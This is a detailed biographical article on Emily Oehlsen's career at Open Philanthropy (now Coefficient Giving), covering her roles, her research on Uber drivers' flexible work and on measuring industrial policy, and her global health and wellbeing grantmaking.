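# Emily Oehlsen's career: from economics research to managing director and president at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving)

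## Which portfolio she led, and when

Emily Oehlsen is an economist and grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. She joined in April 2021, became a managing director in July 2023, and has been president since early 2025, second to the chief executive, Alexander Berger.

As managing director, Oehlsen led the Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) portfolio, which covers health, economic growth, scientific research, aid policy and farm animal welfare. The other portfolio, Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR), deals mainly with advanced AI and pandemics and had its own managing director post. She took over GCR's biosecurity work in mid-2024, while still running GHW, and its AI work in March 2025, as president.

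### The organisation and its two portfolios

Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures remains its main funder. Other donors accounted for about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024 (Berger, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, 2025). In 2025 they supplied over $200 million of a total above $1 billion (Berger, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026).

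Coefficient Giving (2025) gave that growth in outside money as the reason for its new name, which it announced on 18 November 2025. At the same time, it turned its programme areas into funds that several donors can pay into. Its mission and its partnership with Good Ventures did not change.

The two portfolios grew out of a division of labour between Berger and Holden Karnofsky, another co-founder, whom Berger joined as co-chief executive in 2021. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger had for some time led most of the work meant to do verifiable good within our lifetimes, while he had moved towards causes that affect the very long-run future. The organisation then renamed Berger's side, which people had called "near-termist", Global Health and Wellbeing. Oehlsen later took over this portfolio.

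### The sequence of roles

In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced Oehlsen's appointment as managing director on 27 July 2023. She would be "leading all of Global Health and Wellbeing", which Berger had led until then.

Berger describes Oehlsen's earlier roles in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*. She began as a research fellow on the GHW cause prioritisation team, which compares whole problem areas to decide where a grant budget does the most good. She became the team's co-lead in March 2022 and then began running all of GHW on an interim basis "about a year ago". The post is undated, but Berger says Karnofsky left as co-chief executive "last July" (2023) and gives 18 February as a job application deadline. The post therefore dates from January or February 2024, and her interim role began around early 2023. Berger was running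 the whole organisation during Karnofsky's leave of absence before July 2023, which probably explains why GHW needed an interim head.

For her present job there is her staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen*, in a copy from August 2026.

| Date | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Research fellow, GHW cause prioritisation team | Berger, leadership post of early 2024 |
| March 2022 | Co-lead of that team | Berger, same post |
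| About early 2023 | Interim head of GHW | Berger, same post |
| July 2023 | Managing director, GHW | Karnofsky, announcement of 27 July 2023 |
| Mid-2024 | Oversight of biosecurity and pandemic preparedness added | Berger, review of 2024 |
| Announced 6 March 2025 | President, with oversight of AI added | Berger, same review |
| August 2026 | President, leading "work on AI and biosecurity" | Coefficient Giving, staff page |

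The date in the March 2025 entry is when Berger published his annual review. He doesn't date the promotion, and gives a month only for the AI oversight, which she was adding "this month". Klemin (2025), who edited the organisation's newsletter, listed the promotion among the news of the first quarter of 2025. But that list also includes the arrival of Liz Givens, the director of partnerships, who had started in December, so "early 2025" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

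From mid-2024, Oehlsen oversaw GCR's biosecurity team as well as GHW. Claire Zabel, another senior grantmaker, had overseen the team early that year. For some months, Oehlsen's duties were therefore broader than her title, and in late 2024 they included pandemic work. She did not run the AI programme in 2023 or 2024.

Otis Reid succeeded her at Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW). Berger announced his promotion to managing director in the same March 2025 review. Reid had been leading the cause prioritisation team, where Oehlsen had started. The handover was partial at first, since she kept the Science and Global Health R&D programmes when she became president. Reid has since become executive director of GHW, according to MIT Economics' *Alumni spotlight* (2026).

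### Her role since March 2025

Her title has not changed since. Open Philanthropy (2025) called her president in its newsletter of 6 November, twelve days before it changed its name. In the Coefficient Giving letter of March 2026, Berger described her as the president "who oversees our work on global catastrophic risks". A November 2026 copy of Coefficient Giving's running updates on the Effective Altruism Forum still gave her title as president.

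The best evidence is Oehlsen's own statement in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that she had begun leading the grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity 18 months earlier. The post has no date either, but it launches a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, and the web page for that call, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, was last modified on 9 September 2026. Eighteen months before that is March 2025, the month given in Berger's review. She evidently counts from when she led both fields, leaving out the months when she led only biosecurity.

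The leadership around her has changed more than her own role. George Rosenfeld is now deputy director for GCR. Caleb Watney, who co-founded the think tank Institute for Progress, joined in July 2026 as the first managing director of public policy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he oversees US AI policy, government relations and the Abundance & Growth Fund, which backs work on economic growth and scientific progress. Luke Muehlhauser, who previously ran the US AI policy grants, kept AI governance and international policy.

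Watney's hiring probably does not take US AI policy away from Oehlsen. The announcement does not state whom he reports to, but in her September post she counts his hiring among the steps her team had taken to grow. He probably runs that part of the work day to day, while she remains responsible for AI as a whole.

### Why sources disagree

Sources disagree mostly because some are older than others. A 2024 biography describes her as leading global health and farm animal welfare, and a 2026 one as leading AI and biosecurity, and both were correct when published.

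Loose wording accounts for some of the rest. Karnofsky announced her promotion "to Managing Director" in one sentence and named her portfolio in the next. People who summarised the announcement in one line left out the portfolio and called her "the managing director of Open Phil". No such job existed. In early 2024 the organisation had three managing directors, all ranked below Berger. Oehlsen led GHW, Howie Lempel led GCR, and Eric Parrie led operations.

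Lempel's post is the easiest to mistake for hers. He led Open Philanthropy's first work on catastrophic risks in 2014, then was chief executive of two of its major grantees, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and Effective Ventures UK. He came back as a senior adviser at the start of 2024 and within weeks was interim managing director for GCR, a role Berger said would "parallel Emily's". Berger hoped to make the appointment permanent after a trial period.

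That did not happen, and late in 2024 the organisation advertised the job in Open Philanthropy's *[Closed] Managing Director, Global Catastrophic Risks*. The advert gives its deadline as "Sunday, December 1st", which fits 2024. The new managing director would report to Berger, manage about 45 staff, and have the final say on most GCR grants in a portfolio of several hundred million dollars a year. The job could also be narrowed to AI alone if that suited the leading candidate. This would have fitted the existing arrangement, since Oehlsen already oversaw biosecurity.

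Berger does not say in his March 2025 review how the search ended. The failed search for a senior outside hire that he mentions was for a technical AI safety specialist, a more junior post than head of the portfolio. According to the review, the whole leadership team except Oehlsen and Berger had turned over within a year, so Lempel was no longer on it. His later biography, Forethought's *Howie Lempel*, puts his leadership roles at Open Philanthropy in the past. As president, Oehlsen took on the oversight that a GCR managing director would have had. It is unclear whether Berger preferred her to the outside candidates or found none he wanted.

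Cari Tuna was president of Open Philanthropy before Oehlsen. Karnofsky's 2023 announcement quotes Tuna under that title, and the March 2025 review, in an appendix on press coverage, still refers to "Open Philanthropy President Cari Tuna" in connection with a magazine article. A reference from 2023 or 2024 to the president of Open Philanthropy therefore means Tuna.

The title "managing director" now covers a narrower role than it did in 2023, when Oehlsen held it and led every field within GHW. By December 2025, it was held by Lewis Bollard, who leads the farm animal welfare work, and by Jacob Trefethen within GHW (Klemin, 2025, *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*). In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing the New Leader of Our Work on Global Health and Development* (2026) announced Amanda Glassman as managing director for a group of funds on aid and growth. A reader who knows only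 the current organisation chart would therefore think Oehlsen had led just one field within GHW.

### Dating a biography by its wording

Short biographies of Oehlsen circulate without dates, on conference pages and under articles. Three versions show how to place one.

The oldest biography is on Open Philanthropy's staff page, in a copy from April 2024. According to the page, she "leads Open Philanthropy's work on Global Health and Wellbeing", with no mention of AI or biosecurity. A text like this dates from between July 2023 and early 2025, most likely before she took on biosecurity, though a short biography could easily have left that out.

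The middle version is still online at VoxDev, a development economics platform, on the page *Emily Oehlsen*. It describes her as president of Open Philanthropy, overseeing the GCR portfolio together with Scientific Research and Global Health R&D, the same combination Berger announced in March 2025. The page uses the organisation's old name, so the text must have been written before 18 November 2025.

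In the current version of the staff page, she leads "work on AI and biosecurity" and "previously led" global health and farm animal welfare. This wording was already there in April 2026 and uses the organization's new name, so it dates from within about five months of the renaming. The list no longer includes science and global health R&D. She may have handed them over by then, or the page may omit a smaller duty. A new managing director, Anna Bershteyn, was leading that field by the autumn of 2026.

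The change from "Global Catastrophic Risks" (GCR) to "AI and biosecurity" probably reflects plainer wording rather than a narrower job. The introduction to *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026) describes GCR as covering two funds, one for AI and one for biosecurity.

Oehlsen took on oversight of the Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness program, but some copies of Berger's March 2025 review, the most important source, make it appear that Tuna did. On the web page, the sentence on Oehlsen's promotion has a footnote about Tuna, whose title was changing from president to chair. These copies put the footnote in the middle of the paragraph, just before the sentence that begins "She took on oversight of our Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness program". The footnote says that Tuna's responsibilities "will remain the same", so she was not taking on a new programme.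 The paragraph also goes on to say that "she" joined in April 2021 and most recently led GHW.

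## Education and work before Open Philanthropy

Before she joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, Oehlsen trained as an economist and worked at three companies. Her biographies list the employers without dates and give few details about her work there. Her research is better documented. She co-wrote a study of Uber drivers and a paper on how to measure industrial policy, though the second overlapped with her time at Open Philanthropy.

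### Degrees

Oehlsen has a Bachelor of Science in Foreign Service from Georgetown University, where she studied International Political Economy. She then earned a master's degree (MPhil) and a PhD (called a DPhil at Oxford) in economics from Oxford.

Her biographies differ on her Oxford degrees. The Oxford University Business Economics Programme, which runs a one-week course for managers, calls her a doctoral student and lists only the MPhil. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy's staff page also listed only the MPhil. Later profiles at VoxDev and Coefficient Giving list only the DPhil.

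The likely explanation is that she finished her doctorate late. *Measuring Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and colleagues, 2025), which Oehlsen co-wrote, notes that she completed the DPhil while working at Open Philanthropy. She therefore finished between April 2021 and June 2025, and probably after April 2024 if the staff page was up to date. None of her biographies gives her thesis title or the year of the degree, and neither turns up in a search.

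### TGG Group, Uber and DeepMind

TGG Group is a consulting firm co-founded by the economist Steven Levitt, and DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Berger wrote in early 2024 that Oehlsen had "worked on policy and research at DeepMind and Uber", and did not mention TGG Group. Nobody has published a fuller account of her duties, so it is hard to tell how much AI policy experience she brought to her present job.

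Only Oehlsen's job at Uber has a date. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues), a working paper released in March 2017 and revised that June, lists her as an Uber employee with a San Francisco address.

### What flexible hours are worth to Uber drivers

Oehlsen wrote the Uber study with M. Keith Chen and Peter Rossi of UCLA and Judith Chevalier of Yale. They studied how much drivers gain from being able to decide, hour by hour, whether to work. They published the final version in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019.

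Uber gave them records of every hour that US drivers worked on UberX, its standard service, from September 2015 to April 2016. They kept drivers who were active in at least 16 of the 36 weeks. For the main estimates, they used only the 20 largest cities, which left 197,517 drivers and about 102 million hours of work. They counted a driver as working in an hour if the driver spent at least ten minutes of it carrying a passenger or going to pick one up.

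Most of these people drove part-time, and their hours changed from week to week. In about half of all weeks, a driver worked 12 hours or fewer, or not at all. Someone who drove in a particular three-hour block one week had only a 47% chance of driving in the same block the next week.

The authors explain this with the reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a person is willing to work a given hour. Nobody can observe it directly, but choices reveal something about it. If a driver works when the expected pay is $15 an hour and stays home when it is $25, her reservation wage must have changed in between. The model splits it into four parts:

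*reservation wage = usual level for that time of the week + weekly shock + daily shock + hourly shock*

Each driver has a separate usual level for each of nine blocks of the week, which captures regular commitments such as a weekday job. The shocks are surprises such as a sick child or an unexpected bill. A driver works whenever their reservation wage is below the expected pay, measured as the average that drivers in the same city earned in that hour.

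The authors could measure the shocks in dollars because pay changed. A driver whose reservation wage never moved would work every hour that paid more than it and none that paid less. The more loosely a driver's choices follow pay, the larger the shocks must be. For each driver, the authors simulated thousands of sets of reservation wages that fitted the observed choices, and used them to estimate the size of the shocks. Expected pay was around $20 an hour. For the median driver, the hourly shocks had a standard deviation of about $13, the daily ones $9 and the weekly ones $7.

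A driver's surplus from an hour of work is the pay minus the reservation wage, the least the driver would accept. Someone who would have driven for $12 and earns $20 gains $8. Oehlsen and her coauthors calculated each driver's expected weekly surplus under Uber's rules and then under stricter ones with the same hourly pay.

| Arrangement | Median weekly surplus | Median hours worked |
|---|---|---|
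| Uber: decide every hour | $154 | 15.3 |
| Choose the day's hours each morning | $49 | 7.1 |
| Choose the week's hours in advance | $12 | 2.5 |
| Taxi-style: work a full eight-hour shift or none | $19 | 3.1 |
| Keep the same schedule for a month | $0 | 0 |

The first restriction causes the biggest loss. Drivers who must choose their hours each morning can still take a day or a week off when something comes up, but the median surplus falls by about two-thirds. The median driver would need 54% more pay to make up for this restriction and 179% more to make up for the taxi-style shift.

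These figures may be unreliable because pay may itself depend on how many people want to drive. If bad weather keeps drivers at home, Uber's surge pricing raises fares, and the data then show high pay alongside few drivers. The authors checked this using an experiment in Orange County, California, in which Uber had offered randomly chosen drivers 10% more for three weeks. Because many trips didn't qualify, the real increase was only about 2.3%. The model predicted hours about as well for these drivers as for those without the offer, which is reassuring, but the raise was too small to test the model severely.

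The dollar amounts depend more on what drivers are assumed to know about pay. In the main model, drivers can foresee average pay for each hour of each particular week. If they are instead assumed to know only the usual weekly pattern and whether a week is better or worse than normal, the median surplus falls from $160 to $127 in a random sample of 1,000 drivers. (The paper's text also gives $160 as its headline figure, but the full sample yields the $154 in the table.) The proportion lost under stricter rules hardly changed, so the comparison between arrangements is more reliable than the amounts.

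A more basic limit is that everyone in the data had chosen to drive for Uber, so they probably care more about flexibility than most workers. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais in which applicants for call-centre jobs would, on average, give up little pay for flexibility. The stricter arrangements are also harsher than many real jobs, where people can call in sick. Chen and colleagues did not estimate how wages would adjust if Uber disappeared, or weigh flexibility against the benefits that contractors go without. The study therefore can't show whether drivers would be better off as employees.

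Two of the four authors had ties to Uber. Oehlsen worked there, and the company supplied the data through her. Chen still held stock options from his time at Uber, where he had personally run the randomisation in Orange County. Chevalier and Rossi reported no material financial relationships. Uber could review the paper to check that it did not present confidential information misleadingly, but had no right to dispute or influence the findings. The authors disclosed all this, but the conclusion still suited a company whose business relied on drivers working as contractors. Apart from her role in supplying the data, the paper does not specify which parts of the work were Oehlsen's.

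### Measuring industrial policy

Oehlsen later studied which governments try to shape what their economies produce, working with Réka Juhász of the University of British Columbia, Nathan Lane of Oxford and Verónica Pérez, now at Boston University. A first draft of their paper, *The Who, What, When, and How of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and colleagues, 2022), appeared in December 2022, when she was already co-leading Open Philanthropy's cause prioritisation team. The full paper followed in June 2025. That month the four also wrote a VoxDev column on how rich countries are leading a worldwide rise in industrial policy.

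They define industrial policy as deliberate government action to change the makeup of the domestic economy for a public goal. Such policy is hard to count because the same tool can serve different ends. Brazil raised tariffs on telecommunications equipment to strengthen its IT sector, while Pakistan put an extra duty on imports to raise revenue. Only the first is industrial policy, but a simple count of tariffs would include both.

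Juhász and her coauthors therefore classified policies by their stated aims. They used Global Trade Alert, a database whose staff write short English summaries of government measures that affect foreign commerce. After leaving out regional policies and incomplete years, they had 47,283 measures from 2010 to 2022. Research assistants read 2,932 of the summaries and marked each one as industrial policy, not industrial policy, or too vague to tell. Each summary got the label that most assistants chose, and Juhász settled 101 ties.

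The authors then trained BERT, an early language model, on these labels and had it classify the rest. On 440 labelled summaries held back from training, it chose the right category 94% of the time. They also tried classifying policies by the type of measure alone, such as a tariff or a loan. With a simpler model, this did much worse than using the words of the summary, which supports their case against counting tools. The method can't detect a hidden motive, or a policy that a government announced and then carried out badly.

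Between 44% and 62% of the measures with a clear aim were industrial policy, depending on whether support for individual firms is included. Juhász and colleagues found that the number of new industrial policies grew more than thirtyfold from 2010 to 2022, or fifteenfold without the firm-level ones. The 2022 draft, which used an earlier copy of the database and a simpler model, had reported only a doubling during the 2010s. The number clearly rose, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the method.

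The richest fifth of countries introduced five to fifteen times as many industrial policies as the poorest fifth. Subsidies and export finance were the most common tools, and both require money and capable officials. Rich countries also tended to support industries where they already exported strongly, whereas the traditional argument for industrial policy is about helping new industries grow.

Poor countries' policies might be harder to find, so the authors compared the database with a separate OECD list of export restrictions. They found no sign that the database missed more measures in poorer countries. A bigger difficulty is that more than 60% of the summaries from low- and middle-income countries were too vague to classify, against about 20% in the richest group. Even when the authors counted every vague case that might be industrial policy, the richest countries stayed ahead of the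 poorest. They still warn that their method may miss cheaper approaches, such as officials and firms meeting to solve an industry's problems.

The World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that developing economies use industrial policy more intensively than advanced ones. According to its figures, business subsidies in upper-middle-income countries average 4.2% of GDP, the highest on record. In a notice for a talk on the report, the World Bank (2026) also points to the structure of import tariffs and the range of industries that national development plans target.

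Much of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. Juhász and colleagues count the number of policies, so a small loan scheme matters as much as a large subsidy programme. The World Bank looks at amounts relative to the size of the economy, but total subsidies and tariffs include many measures with other aims, which is the problem the text method was meant to solve. Rich countries may well announce more industrial policies while middle-income countries spend a larger share of their income on them. The column's claim that advanced economies lead the surge is sound for the number of recorded policies, but much less certain for their scale.

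Oehlsen's name may not appear on the paper now. The National Bureau of Economic Research currently lists it, under the same number, as Juhász, Lane and Perez (2025), *Measuring Industrial Policy*, and gives no reason for the change. The new abstract focuses on support for established export industries and no longer mentions the gap between rich and poor countries. Her column matches the June 2025 version, which has all four names.

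## Leading global health and wellbeing grantmaking, 2021 to early 2025

Oehlsen's first large project at Open Philanthropy was the Regranting Challenge, a $150 million competition for other foundations. It opened in February 2022, when she was still a research fellow, and her superiors later cited it when they promoted her. As head of Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW), she published the method behind its grants, helped launch a fund against lead poisoning, and defended how GHW divided money between people and farm animals.

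### The Regranting Challenge

In *Open Philanthropy's Regranting Challenge*, Berger, Oehlsen and Smith (2022) called it a major shortcoming of philanthropy that a foundation's budget depends on its donors, however good its grants are, while a company that serves its customers well usually grows. They also believed that some other grantmakers did better work in their own fields than Open Philanthropy could, so they offered to add to those grantmakers' budgets instead of copying their work. They planned to pick one to five programmes in health, economic development or climate change and roughly double each one's budget for three years.

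*Gates, USAID among Open Philanthropy's $150M regrant contest winners* (Beasley, 2023) reports that the contest was inspired by 100&Change, a MacArthur Foundation competition that gives $100 million to a single proposal. Open Philanthropy's version judged past results before future plans. Programmes could enter if they had given away more than $10 million a year for at least three years. Over 100 foundations expressed interest, and more than 60 of them wrote up to 5,000 words on their track records. Only the ten finalists had to propose how they would spend the money, and outside experts reviewed those proposals.

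Smith, Oehlsen and Berger (2023), in *Announcing the Awardees for Our $150M Regranting Challenge*, named five winning programmes that January.

| Programme | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation, global health innovation | $65m | $40m for trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, $25m to help a new manufacturer supply cholera vaccine |
| Development Innovation Ventures, at the US aid agency USAID | $45m | Early-stage development projects |
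| Eleanor Crook Foundation | $25m | Research and advocacy on malnutrition |
| Tara Climate Foundation | $10m | Climate groups in Asia, outside China and India |
| Gates Foundation, global education | $5m | Better teaching of reading and arithmetic in poorer countries |

None of the winners were among the programmes the organisers had thought most likely to get money, which is a good argument for an open call. The organisers also found that many applicants had excellent results on average but a weaker case for what extra money would achieve. The competition took up a lot of applicants' time, as Smith and colleagues acknowledged, and most applicants won nothing.

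Nearly half the money went to the Gates Foundation, one of the richest foundations in the world. This fits the aim of backing the best work, but it weakens the claim that good grantmakers lack funds to grow, since the foundation might have paid for the same projects itself. Cecilia Conrad, who advised on the design, told Beasley that large problems need scale and that pooling money is one way to achieve it.

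### What happened to the two largest projects

The $40 million tuberculosis grant supports a trial of MTBVAC, a single-dose vaccine from the Spanish company Biofabri. The only approved vaccine, BCG, is over a century old and does not prevent the disease in adolescents or adults. Tuberculosis killed 1.23 million people in 2024, according to *Phase 2b clinical trial of promising TB vaccine candidate MTBVAC* (2026) by IAVI, the non-profit research organisation that sponsors the trial.

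The first volunteers received their doses on 19 February 2025. *First doses announced in phase 2 trial for TB vaccine candidate*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre (CIDRAP), gave the planned enrolment as about 4,300 people with latent infection, who carry the bacterium without being ill. The trial later grew to 5,500 people in South Africa, Kenya and Tanzania, including some who had never been exposed, and finished enrolling on 16 July 2026. In an earlier, smaller trial, the vaccine was about as safe as BCG and produced immune responses at least as strong as those from a repeat dose of BCG. Because immune responses don't guarantee protection, the larger trial counts cases of lung disease.

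Researchers must now follow the participants for two years, so the main result is unlikely before mid-2028. Carlos Martín, who helped design the vaccine, considers approval around 2029 or 2030 "quite realistic", according to Europa Press' *La vacuna española contra la tuberculosis completa dos hitos clínicos* (2026). That looks optimistic for adults, because a phase 3 trial in India, the last stage before approval, had not yet started in October 2026. Approval for newborns could come sooner, because researchers have already vaccinated 7,120 of them in a separate phase 3 trial.

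In 2025, the Trump administration dismantled USAID, which housed Development Innovation Ventures (DIV). According to *New fund revives USAID's 'discovery engine' outside of government* (Cheney, 2026), the closure put more than 100 active awards at risk. Open Philanthropy ended its grant agreement and recovered the money DIV had not spent.

In February 2026, DIV's former leaders restarted it as an independent non-profit, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from Coefficient Giving and an anonymous donor (Fortune, 2026). The fund aims to give $25 million a year, a little over half of DIV's budget at USAID. According to DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions*, $20 million of the $48 million was emergency money for projects that had lost their USAID grants, and the other $28 million is for the next four years. That comes to $7 million a year, so the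 fund still has to raise most of its target. Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate and the fund's scientific director, told Fortune that private donors were "only filling part of the gap".

The selection process had favored a strong track record, which DIV had, but that record did not protect DIV when a new government closed the whole agency.

### A common unit for health and income

Every winner also had to clear Open Philanthropy's "bar", the minimum good the organisation must expect a dollar to do before spending it. Oehlsen explained how this works in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024), published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. She discussed the same approach, and how it sometimes goes wrong, in *Maximising impact*, a VoxDev interview from July 2024.

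The aim is to equalise marginal returns. If the next dollar does more good in malaria than in cancer, the funder moves money to malaria until the best opportunities there run out and the next dollar would do equal good in either. Comparing very different benefits requires a common unit, which Oehlsen calls "OP dollars". One OP dollar is the benefit of giving $1 to a person who earns $50,000 a year.

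A dollar means more to someone poorer. The model is logarithmic, so a 1% rise in income is worth the same to anyone:

*value in OP dollars = $50,000 × number of people × ln(1 + proportional rise in income) × years*

In her example, doubling one person's income for one year is worth $50,000 × ln(2), or about 35,000 OP dollars, whether the person starts with $500 or $50,000. Doubling the $500 income costs $500, so each dollar spent buys about 70 OP dollars of benefit, compared with about 0.7 for the $50,000 income, which costs $50,000 to double.

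Open Philanthropy measures health in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. It values preventing the loss of one DALY at 100,000 OP dollars, about three times as much as doubling a person's income for a year. Oehlsen based this rate on studies of what people pay, or say they would pay, for a lower risk of death. In most of these studies, an extra healthy year is worth between half and ten times a person's annual income. Because the range is so wide, choosing an exact rate is a matter of judgement. She suspects that the rate undervalues health, but she saw the lower figure as the cautious choice because most of the portfolio already went to health.

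In 2021, Open Philanthropy published a bar of 1,000 OP dollars of benefit for each dollar spent. To meet it, a health grant had to save a year of healthy life for $100 or less. Cash gifts to people living on $500 a year fell well short, since even the first dollar was worth only 100 OP dollars. The bar rose by about 50% during 2022, which Smith and colleagues attributed largely to a fall in the organisation's available assets. If it rose from 1,000, a healthy year could then cost no more than about $67.

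Oehlsen lists three ways Open Philanthropy departs from common practice in economics. It values a year of life equally everywhere, although people in rich countries can pay far more to protect theirs. It adds up gains and losses across people as if everyone had the same utility function, whereas many economists avoid comparing utility between people. And it generally weighs benefits in different years using interest rates chosen on ethical grounds instead of market or government rates. The first two choices both direct money towards poor countries, and a reader who rejects them would get a different portfolio from the same data.

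### Choosing a cause: lead

These calculations only work once a funder knows what it might pay for. Open Philanthropy assesses unfamiliar problems by asking how many people a problem harms and how badly (importance), how little money it already attracts (neglectedness), and whether a donor could make progress (tractability). Oehlsen treats these tests as a substitute for a full cost-effectiveness estimate. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes the same criteria.

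Her main example is lead poisoning. The 2019 Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 900,000 deaths and 22 million DALYs a year to lead, with more than 95% of that harm outside rich countries. Other estimates of deaths were higher, up to 5.5 million a year. Donors were spending only about $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem in poorer countries. The lower figure works out to 45 cents per DALY, roughly a hundredth of the spending per DALY on malaria or tuberculosis.

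A low ratio could also mean that nobody knows how to help, so grantmakers needed separate evidence that the problem was tractable. In Bangladesh, where some producers brightened turmeric with lead chromate, the share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021, after researchers tested market samples and the government began fining sellers. Oehlsen acknowledged that much of the evidence on lead and intelligence is observational, and that poorer children tend to have both more lead in their blood and other disadvantages. She also acknowledged that researchers don't know well which sources of lead matter most, so a grant could pay to clean up the wrong one.

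She raised a broader worry that the method may favour small, measurable improvements over basic science or large changes whose effects are hard to trace. GHW did fund such work, including the protein design research of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so it evidently did not choose grants by the estimates alone.

### The lead fund and other new programmes

Open Philanthropy's work on lead became part of a new programme, Global Public Health Policy, in November 2023, a few months after Oehlsen's promotion. The programme also covers air pollution and suicide by pesticide (Oehlsen, Mousa and Simonson, 2025, *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2024*).

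Open Philanthropy launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund (LEAF) in September 2024, at the time of the UN General Assembly. LEAF was its first collaborative fund and, according to *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund*, its biggest experiment so far in working with other donors. Berger reported in March 2025 that LEAF had raised $104 million to spend over four years. The donors included the Gates Foundation, the ELMA Foundation, the Livelihood Impact Fund, the Alpha Epsilon Fund, the 10x Better Foundation, Lucinda Southworth and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *LEAF — Lead Exposure Reduction*, lists $20 million for the fund in September 2024. If Good Ventures added nothing later, outside donors supplied about four-fifths of the total.

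Spread evenly over four years, $104 million is $26 million a year, about double what all donors had been giving before. LEAF has since made more than 20 grants totaling over $60 million, and its first-year grants more than tripled worldwide philanthropic funding for the problem, according to Coefficient Giving's *Lead Exposure Action Fund*. Early recipients included Pure Earth and the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which helps governments regulate lead paint. Some of the money now funds research to fill gaps in the evidence. In mid-2026, the Center for Global Development and Coefficient Giving invited bids for up to $5 million in research grants, according to Bonnifield's *CGD Lead Poisoning Update*.

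The fund has clearly drawn money to a neglected problem, but the spending figures don't show how much it has lowered lead levels in children's blood.

The other new programme was for economic growth in low- and middle-income countries. Open Philanthropy had long considered growth central to reducing extreme poverty but doubted that donors could do much to increase growth. Berger wrote that encouraging early signs from trial grants had changed the organisation's view. It began looking for someone to lead the programme while Oehlsen ran GHW, and planned to give at least $30 million over three years. The programme's grants came after she had become president.

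Berger says that Oehlsen helped launch LEAF, and that research by her successor, Otis Reid, contributed to the work on both lead and growth.

### What the $900 million counts

In the review announcing Oehlsen's promotion to president, Berger wrote that as head of GHW she "oversaw the allocation of more than $900 million", the largest figure in her biographies from this period. He said the money went to scientific research, policy advocacy, global development and work against the worst factory farming practices.

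The figure is a total for her time in charge, about two years including the interim period. It covers the whole portfolio, not grants she chose herself. Programme officers found most of the opportunities, and GiveWell recommended many of the largest grants. In 2024, Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to charities that GiveWell recommends. The later figure of over $2 billion dates from her presidency.

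Berger mentions LEAF separately, so the $900 million probably excludes other donors' contributions to it. It is less clear whether the figure includes the Regranting Challenge, because Open Philanthropy announced those awards in January 2023, around when Oehlsen took over on an interim basis.

Oehlsen and colleagues described a wide range of funded work, including sickle cell screening in Nigeria, India and Ghana, a campaign for New York City's largest zoning reform in decades, and efforts to get British supermarkets to pledge more room for chickens. They estimated that the pledges their grantees had secured would affect 350 million chickens a year.

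### The dispute over animal welfare

In 2023, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, whom Oehlsen addressed as Ariel, argued that Open Philanthropy should spend much more of its global health and wellbeing funding on chickens. Farm animal welfare had received an average of 17% of that funding, and the critic wanted its share to rise over several years until it approached a majority.

The argument started from a calculation Karnofsky had published in 2016. Campaigns to persuade companies to give up caged eggs seemed to spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. GiveWell's best malaria charity needed about $100 to save one year of human life. If hens and humans counted equally, the campaigns would do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and if a human counted for 100 times as much as a hen,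 the campaigns would still do 100 times as much.

The critic then used newer estimates from Rethink Priorities, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded to compare the welfare of different species. By these estimates, cage-free campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best global health charities. The critic argued that closing this gap would require believing either that pleasure and pain make up only about a thousandth of human welfare, or that the same suffering matters 1,000 times more in a human simply because of species. The critic found both views implausible.

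In her reply on the forum, Oehlsen thanked the critic and agreed that Open Philanthropy had shared little of its thinking. Her own estimate of the gap was "within one order of magnitude, not three", and she considered a difference of that size to be within the margin of error. She gave three reasons:

- The best campaigns had already received funding in the seven years since 2016. She put the next dollar at about a fifth as effective as the average in the analysis the critic relied on.
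- Open Philanthropy assumed a narrower range between an animal's best and worst experiences than one of the analyses behind the critic's case.
- It gave animals lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities did, based partly on earlier work by her colleague Luke Muehlhauser.

Only the first reason, weaker opportunities, came with a number, a factor of five. Getting from 1,000 to below 10 takes a factor of more than 100, so the remaining factor of 20 or more must come mostly from the other two assumptions, which are the hardest to check. When the critic asked for those figures, Oehlsen declined to give them because she was too unsure of them and did not want people to read too much into them.

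She also said that GHW did not compare people and animals directly. Each had its own bar, and Open Philanthropy divided money between them by "worldview diversification", giving a share to each of several moral outlooks that seem reasonable. She was unsure whether to keep this approach. If she became confident that the two bars should be equal and that the gap was large, she expected to move money after giving staff plenty of notice.

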